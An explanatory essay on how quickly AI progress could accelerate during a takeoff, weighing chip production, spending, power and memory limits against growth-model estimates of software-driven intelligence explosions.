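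Expanding chip production is the slowest step in increasing compute. New equipment for an existing factory takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and more time to install and tune until most of the chips work. Building a new factory in the United States took about two and a half years on average between 2010 and 2020, not counting permits and other preparation. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that AI chips took up about 15 per cent of the world's chip-making capacity. If so, that share could grow less than sevenfold, or by fewer than three doublings, before further growth had to come from new factories or better chips.

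### Does growth slow as orders get larger?

Building a new factory requires about 10,000 times as much investment as the cheapest compute rental, and it takes over four years longer to provide compute. Epoch AI therefore estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the delay between investing and having the compute. It thinks this will slow growth, because investors don't know how much more compute will earn and prefer to see the results of one expansion before paying for the next. If they commit to each tenfold increase only when the previous one is in use, compute can grow 3.2-fold a year with a two-year delay, but only 1.8-fold with a four-year delay. OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion in mid-2025. On the trend at the time, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer delays to push that back to about 2035.

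The evidence since then is mixed. Chip sales have grown more slowly than in 2023, and the expected gap after Colossus 2 is longer than the gaps between earlier records. But the leading labs have not slowed their spending. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Builders have also overlapped projects instead of waiting for results. Meta, for example, started Hyperion while it was still building Prometheus. Epoch AI first expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but later projected it would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028.

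Those examples weaken the argument about investors more than the argument about construction. Overlapping projects let compute grow quickly despite long delays, but only if companies start them years ahead. Most of the chips that arrive during the first year of a takeoff will be ones that companies planned for before it began.

### Money, power and memory in 2026

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that spending on AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. According to a June 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After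 that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

Once the leading labs use most of the world's chips, total spending would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year, even if chips keep improving at the usual rate. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 per cent of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Funding could therefore limit compute growth before a takeoff and limit it much less during one, although chip production would still be limited by the factories already built.

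Electricity demand is rising almost as quickly. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company forecast a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI would need the output of ten more large power stations within two years. A station usually takes at least that long to build, so most of the power has to come from existing plants or projects already under way.

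AI chips also need fast memory, which is made in separate factories. A memory shortage like the one in 2026 can delay the production of finished AI chips even when there is spare capacity to make processors. But the growth figures above count only arithmetic, and better memory makes each operation more useful. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a finding from November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its index for agents accounts for memory and communication between chips. If automated researchers run much like today's agents, the number that the hardware can support could grow faster than one would expect from arithmetic capacity alone.

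Demand for compute still exceeded supply. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Companies therefore had a strong incentive to add compute faster than they did.

### Moving chips from other uses

A lab can enlarge its training runs without waiting for new chips by taking chips away from experiments or from serving customers. Suppose it uses a tenth of its compute for final training runs, its total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and it wants training compute to keep growing fivefold a year. The share used for training then has to double each year, to 20, 40 and 80 per cent, and in the fourth year it would have to exceed 100 per cent. A lab would stop earlier, because serving customers pays for the chips and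 experiments produce new methods. In its analysis of construction delays, Epoch AI thought that labs could sustain fivefold growth this way for another one to two years.

During a takeoff, a lab might want chips more for research than for a single training run. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI. If it had stopped serving users, it could have doubled its research compute almost immediately. Doubling research compute would speed up software progress by about 70 per cent, according to the exponents Greenblatt used for a fully automated lab. But a lab can do this only once, and it would lose its revenue from users.

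Labs can also get chips from one another and from the rest of the economy. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. A deal like this can move hundreds of thousands of chips to another lab far faster than anyone could build a new site, but it doesn't increase the total number of chips in the world.

Leading labs could still acquire much more of the world's existing compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped labs together used less than half. A lab in OpenAI's position could therefore increase its compute seven- to tenfold if it obtained every AI chip in the world. Through ordinary competition, labs would take years to get near that limit. If two labs start with a fifth of the world's compute between them and their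 compute grows a third faster than the total, they will use about 80 per cent of it after five years. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the world's total.

Chips scattered across many sites are also less useful for a single large training run, which needs fast connections between them. They can still run automated researchers or separate small experiments. Companies have linked several campuses for a single training run, but only below frontier scale.

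### Better chips and more factories

AI could also shorten the delays. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two feedback loops through hardware, in addition to one in which AI improves its own software. In the first, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Better chips run more and better AI researchers, which design still better chips. In the second, robots mine the materials for chips and build and operate the factories, and the additional chips help to design better robots.

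| Feedback loop | Main delay | Room for growth in effective compute | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model, less for later adjustments | About 10¹²-fold | 50% |
| Chip design | Months to adapt factories, many more to produce the chips | About 10⁶-fold | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth | 80% |

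Forethought's probability estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation. Forethought is most confident that chip production, the slowest feedback loop, would accelerate, because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories, provided that materials don't run short. Software is the fastest loop, but Forethought gives it only an even chance of accelerating without help from hardware.

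Estimates of how far each loop could go are very rough. For software, Forethought assumes that training the first AI at the level of top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations, about 100,000 times as many as a person's learning. It also assumes that efficiency could improve to 10 million times that of the human brain. For chip design, present technology allows about a hundredfold improvement. The rest of the estimated improvement would require chips close to Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy for ordinary computation. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and at that pace the first hundredfold improvement would take about 11 years. AI designers would have to work much faster than human designers to make a difference within a short takeoff.

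A better chip design raises the world's total compute only gradually, as new chips replace or outnumber the old ones. Suppose the world's stock of compute is on course to grow 2.5-fold in a year, and halfway through the year a new design doubles the performance of every chip sold from then on. The stock will end the year at 3.4 times its starting level, which is 37 per cent more than it would have been. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that factories switch to the new design overnight. A software change that doubles efficiency can improve every chip already in use. A faster program for running models may take effect the same day, while a better method of pre-training takes effect only when a new model is ready, about three months later.

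### How the length of a takeoff changes the answer

If chip sales kept growing at their recent rate, the stock of compute would grow 1.6-fold in six months. Software that improved threefold a year, one of the lower historical estimates, would improve 1.7-fold in the same time. So at today's rates, hardware isn't clearly less important than software, even over a short period. Software would matter more if automation sped up research well before it sped up construction. If software progress became five times as fast, software would improve 16-fold in six months, and the stock of compute would take three years to grow as much at its recent rate. Compute bottlenecks might prevent that speedup, and the gain would be smaller if the new methods needed ever larger training runs.

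The claim that software can change faster than hardware is therefore well supported for a takeoff lasting less than a year. A leading lab could still increase its own compute severalfold by moving or renting chips, which might matter as much as a major new method. But it could not do this every few months, whereas it might improve its software that often. The stock of chips at the start of the takeoff would also limit how many automated researchers and experiments the lab could run.

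Over three years, the same growth in sales would increase the stock about 16-fold, and over five years about 100-fold. Data centres and power plants ordered at the start would open well before the end of either period, and a new chip factory might open within five years. AI would also have time to improve chip designs and get them into production. Hardware would then be a major source of progress, especially if software gains run out. In one scenario that Forethought considers plausible, rapid software progress slows after about a thousandfold gain, and later growth has to come from the slower hardware feedback loops. Progress would then depend mainly on software for the first months and on chip design and construction for the following years.

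## What growth models predict for takeoff

Adding chips takes longer than improving software, but the length of a takeoff also depends on feedback. Better AI systems speed up later progress by doing more of the research and earning money that pays for more chips. Growth models, which economists developed to explain how research raises productivity, can represent these feedback loops. They combine estimates of how quickly each input grows with formulas for how much progress it produces.

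### From partial to full automation

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy contains one of the earliest full models of an AI takeoff. It covers the period from AI that could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that training the later system would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, an increase from 10³² to 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms. He considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. For example, GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest a gap of only about 100-fold.

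A training run's effective compute depends on software, how many operations a dollar buys, and how much the developer spends. That spending depends on how much the world spends on AI compute and what share goes to the largest run. Davidson estimated how quickly each input would grow once investors recognised AI's potential, excluding any help from AI itself.

| Input | Assumed growth |
|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute used for the largest run | 3-fold a year, up to a limit |
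| World spending on AI compute | Doubles every 3 years |
| Operations per dollar | Double every 3 years at first, then faster |
| Software | Doubles every 2.2 years |

Moving more of the world's chips into the largest training run supplies about one of the four factors of ten in his best guess. The other inputs together supply the remaining three at about 0.4 a year, so takeoff lasts about eight years. Software supplies roughly one factor of ten in that time, so about three quarters of the progress comes from compute.

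Davidson deliberately chose a low rate of software progress. One of the lower estimates from the historical record is that software improves threefold a year. At that rate, with the other inputs growing as he assumed, takeoff lasts about four years and software supplies about half of the progress. His original figures therefore don't show that compute would dominate.

AI then speeds up both software and hardware research. If AI automates half of the research tasks, people can focus on the other half, which doubles output. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the remaining human tasks limit how much this helps. With Davidson's guess for how strong that limit is, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1 / (1 − x) and at most 1 / (1 − x)³. Automating half therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it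 by 4 to 64.

With his best-guess inputs, this help from AI shortens takeoff from about 12 years to 5. The 12-year estimate accounts for some bottlenecks that the eight-year estimate leaves out. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, the median takeoff lasted about three years, and 80 per cent of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

Takeoffs of less than a year happened mostly when the gap was small and developers could cross much of it by moving chips into the largest training run. In some of these cases, AI was already doing much of the research when takeoff began. So even the fastest takeoffs in this model can depend heavily on compute. Davidson expects software to matter more once AI matches human professionals. He thinks AI would then probably far surpass them in less than a year, mainly because it would increase the effort going into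 software research more than tenfold.

### When software progress accelerates by itself

Eth and Davidson assume that AI can already do all AI research, which is where that takeoff ends, and hold hardware fixed. Software progress then accelerates if better software adds to research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. They measure this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles, and the condition is met if r is above 1.

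One example starts with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes three papers. The two researchers write them in a month and a half, and the chips can then run four. If the next doubling takes four and a half papers, the four researchers need just over a month. Each doubling takes 75 per cent as long as the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would take eight months in total. In practice, physical limits would slow progress before then.

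If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, because the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days.

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Total |
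|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | About 300 days |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 1.4 | 30, 25, 20, 17, 14 | About 105 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.5, 5 | About 73 days |

Software improves 32-fold within a year in every row, including the one where progress is slowing. Whether r is above 1 greatly affects what happens later, but the time to the first 32-fold gain depends at least as much on the starting speed. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025. They guess that millions of automated researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two, though a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent much of that speedup.

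Estimates of r come from comparing past software progress with growth in the number of researchers. Epoch AI's central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for SAT solvers. Eth and Davidson give more weight to computer vision and report that preliminary work on language models suggested a value at least as high.

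These estimates include people as the only research input, but researchers also had more compute every year. If that compute produced some of the progress, doubling the number of researchers on fixed hardware would achieve less than r implies. The computer vision figure is also based on the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson respond that a lab can use more efficient training to produce more capable researchers instead of a larger number of them.

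### Measuring the loop before full automation

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to its own improvement for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Their condition is

return to research × research's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort. If progress has been steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume both have grown about threefold a year, so the return is ln(3) / ln(3), or 1.

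The model uses a value of 6.5 for capability's response to efficiency, so multiplying effective compute by 2.7 raises the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by 6.5 points. A tenfold increase raises it by about 15 points.

How much research speeds up as AI becomes more capable is the hardest to measure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's engineers said Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, or 0.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain.

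Multiplying the three values gives

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

If AI doubles algorithmic efficiency, capability rises by about 4.5 ECI points, which raises research effort by half. In the long run, that extra effort raises efficiency only another 1.5-fold. Each round of gains is therefore smaller than the last, and progress slows unless labs keep adding people or compute. To pass the threshold where the gains stop shrinking, each ECI point would have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent.

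This result depends heavily on the disputed rate of software progress. If software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is ln(10) / ln(3), or 2.1, and the product rises to 1.23. The table shows the same calculation for other rates, with the other values unchanged.

| Software gain per year | Return to research | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
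| 6 | 1.63 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 3.56 | 2.08 |

The product reaches 1 when software improves about 6.5-fold a year, which is well within the error margins of the historical studies. But the other values may not stay the same. If software improved tenfold a year and training compute fivefold, effective compute would grow 50-fold. With a response of 6.5, the ECI would rise by about 25 points a year, but it has risen by only about 14. Lowering the response to match the actual rise brings the product back to just under 0.7. The figure of 1.23 is therefore plausible only if the training compute behind the best models has hardly grown, as was true for a while around the release of GPT-5.

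Faster growth in research effort would also lower the product, because labs would have needed a larger increase in effort to achieve the same progress. Each unit of added effort, including any that AI supplies, would then contribute less. Cunningham and colleagues estimate total effort by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. Staff numbers have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. They have no figures for spending on automated researchers, which has recently grown very quickly. If total research effort grew fivefold a year, the product would be 0.40 with threefold software progress and 0.84 with tenfold.

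Eth and Davidson's argument is about full automation, so a result below 1 today doesn't contradict it. People still do much of the research, so doubling efficiency currently raises research effort by only half. Once AI does all of it, the same doubling could let a lab run twice as many AI researchers on its chips. If the lab had enough compute for their experiments, research effort would double, and Cunningham and colleagues' condition would reduce to Eth and Davidson's. They expect research to respond more strongly as AI improves, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

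### Short spurts and other loops

The product could also rise above 1 for a while and then fall back. AI is likely to help most with research whose results are easy to check, such as writing faster programs for chips. If those programs already use 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, better ones can at most double its output. Similarly, if two stages of training each use half of the compute, cutting one stage's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency. AI would have to improve the other stage as well for progress to keep accelerating.

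AI can also add to research effort by making models cheaper to run, which lets a lab run more automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add this as a separate loop, which could push the total above 1 even if the main product stays below it, but they doubt the loop is strong at present. In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost more at first, roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speedup, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

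In another loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to train more capable AI. If revenue rises steeply enough with capability, this loop can accelerate progress without better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated its strength, but they expect it to be slower than the software loop, which is plausible given how long data centres and chip factories take to build.

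### When better algorithms have to wait for compute

These calculations assume that software and compute multiply independently. With C for capability, A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute, the usual formula is

C = A × T

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here a better algorithm helps only until A reaches T. After that, developers need more training compute to benefit from it. The table uses arbitrary units.

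| Training compute (T) | Algorithms (A) | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million | 100 million |

The formulas give the same results as long as compute stays ahead of algorithms, so historical data from such a period wouldn't show which one is right. Their predictions differ for a takeoff on fixed hardware. If automated researchers improve algorithms a hundredfold, AI becomes a hundred times more capable under the usual formula, but no more capable under the extreme alternative until new chips arrive.

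The ablation experiments suggest something between the two. Forethought calculates from them that holding training runs at 10¹⁸ operations cuts algorithmic progress to a little over half its usual pace. If r falls in the same proportion, the estimate of 1.4 from computer vision becomes 0.75, which is too low for acceleration, and the product of 0.59 falls to about 0.32. In its later essay on data, Forethought accepts that an effect of this size could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion.

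The same evidence has a more optimistic interpretation. Researchers may have found methods that need a lot of compute because they expected to have it. They had less use for methods that improve small training runs, and they couldn't test methods for much larger ones. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for different improvements, as academic researchers with small budgets already do. Economists call this directed technical change. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement might still be possible on fixed compute if AI researchers redirected their work this way.

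Ablations can't distinguish between these explanations, because they test only methods that researchers found while compute was growing. Any value of r estimated from past data is therefore very uncertain.

The amount of compute at the start of the takeoff may also matter, because scale-dependent methods are easier to notice in larger runs. In Forethought's example, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at the scale of 2026, perhaps with a 100-fold advantage in compute instead of the 1,000-fold advantage of a well-built one. A lab that had recently expanded its training runs could therefore have many useful methods left to find at its new scale. Automated researchers might work through this backlog quickly even if the lab got no more chips.

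### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

A lab can improve its automated researchers by making them cheaper to run or by making them able to do more of the work. Most growth models treat these gains as interchangeable, so that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this is implausible for AI research, and gives a separate takeoff condition for each kind of gain.

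In one growth model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Sustained acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost at once, but the lab still has to wait for people to do the rest, while improving only capability spreads a fixed stock of chips over more tasks.

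For efficiency, the return is again a ratio of growth rates:

efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The numerator corresponds to AI becoming about 2.5 times as efficient every year, and the denominator to the number of researchers growing 2.4-fold. The ratio is only just above the threshold of 1.

The share of research tasks that AI can do cannot be observed directly, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how it changes. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much work lies beyond a given horizon, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in horizons to software and excludes the rest, which he attributes to more compute. His estimate of the capability return is 3.45,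 far above the threshold.

When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two, which held in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

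Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result for efficiency. If research effort grew threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return would fall from 1.07 to 0.84. The estimate of efficiency progress also combines four sources with widely different figures. The highest, based on the price of running open models, is a gain of 3.2 times a year. The lowest is about 9 per cent a year and includes only training improvements that work equally well at every scale. Used alone, it would give a return of about 0.1. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the other gains would continue on fixed compute, and whether methods for running models depend on scale as much as methods for training them.

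In this model, doubling the number of chips has the same immediate effect as halving the compute each automated researcher needs. If Tadepalli is right that efficiency is the likely bottleneck in a software takeoff, more chips would directly relieve it.

The model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers. It leaves out training runs and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for either would stop an explosion. It also never reaches full automation, and it counts AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as a gain in efficiency. The 49 per cent therefore applies to the narrower question of whether AI could take over research work fast enough if nothing else were scarce.

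### Data during a takeoff

Growth models usually treat software progress as a single quantity, although much of it may come from better data. Forethought expects data to become harder to improve during a takeoff. Labs now improve their data by filtering human-written text, paying experts for worked answers and turning existing software into practice tasks. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. It could do this by thinking longer about each one, but that would take compute away from other research.

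Today's models learned about transformers from millions of explanations, questions and programs, but if automated researchers invent a replacement, the only material about it will be what they write themselves. People can learn a new idea from a few papers, but AI systems that still need many examples might understand their own invention less well than the method it replaced. They could write a large set of examples to learn from, though this would take time and compute.

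Forethought thinks these data problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they would make every step harder by about the same amount. In Eth and Davidson's example, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If the shortage of data makes each one 50 per cent longer, they take 3, 2.25 and 1.7 months, and the whole series lasts 12 months instead of 8. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

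This argument fails if the handicap keeps growing. In the same example, the doublings would stop getting shorter if the extra difficulty increased the time needed by a further third at each step. That could happen if each generation's work were harder to check than the last. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap but has no measurements of it, because no lab has yet had to work mostly with data better than people can produce.

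A shortage of data could also make AI improve more slowly at other work than at AI research. Automated researchers can study their own work closely, but they may have little information about how people do most other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the economy. If the narrow ones accelerate first, a takeoff could look fast to an AI lab but slow by Davidson's measure, which covers all cognitive tasks.

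Forethought expects that delay to be short because an explosion would probably produce AI that learns from as few examples as people do. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would provide more than 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such recordings, but Forethought guesses that competition would lead most to cooperate. It also guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

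### What tenfold effective compute would buy

Forecasts of effective compute still need to be translated into what the resulting AI could do. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that once AI matches the best human researchers, a lab could use a tenfold increase in effective compute to run about three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and somewhat more able. He estimates the gain in ability at about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. His more cautious estimate is a gain like moving from 20th best in a field to the best.

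The estimate of ability comes partly from exams that people also take. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, and Greenblatt thinks it had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. Successive versions of OpenAI's early reasoning models improved by similar amounts in programming and mathematics competitions. Comparisons of human brain size and IQ suggest a larger gain of 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in training compute.

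Greenblatt's median guess is that software improvements would multiply effective compute about a million-fold in the first year after full automation, if the lab went as fast as it could. That gain equals roughly five years of overall AI progress at the earlier rate. In his scenario, the lab starts with 20,000 automated researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person and about as able as the tenth-best human researcher. A year later it has 20 million, each working 200 times as fast as a person. Their ability is about six standard deviations above the best people, which is probably outside the range of human variation.

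Redwood Research presents these figures as speculative. They extrapolate a pattern seen within the range of human ability far beyond that range, where extra ability may bring much smaller benefits. The million-fold median is also much higher than Davidson's forecast, which put the chance of even a 100,000-fold gain at no more than 40 per cent.

If Greenblatt is right, hardware would add little to the total growth that year. At its recent rate, the world's stock of chips would grow about 3.3-fold, or half an order of magnitude, while software would contribute six orders of magnitude. To fit several generations of models into the year, the lab would need shorter training runs, which Greenblatt expects to favour smaller and faster models.
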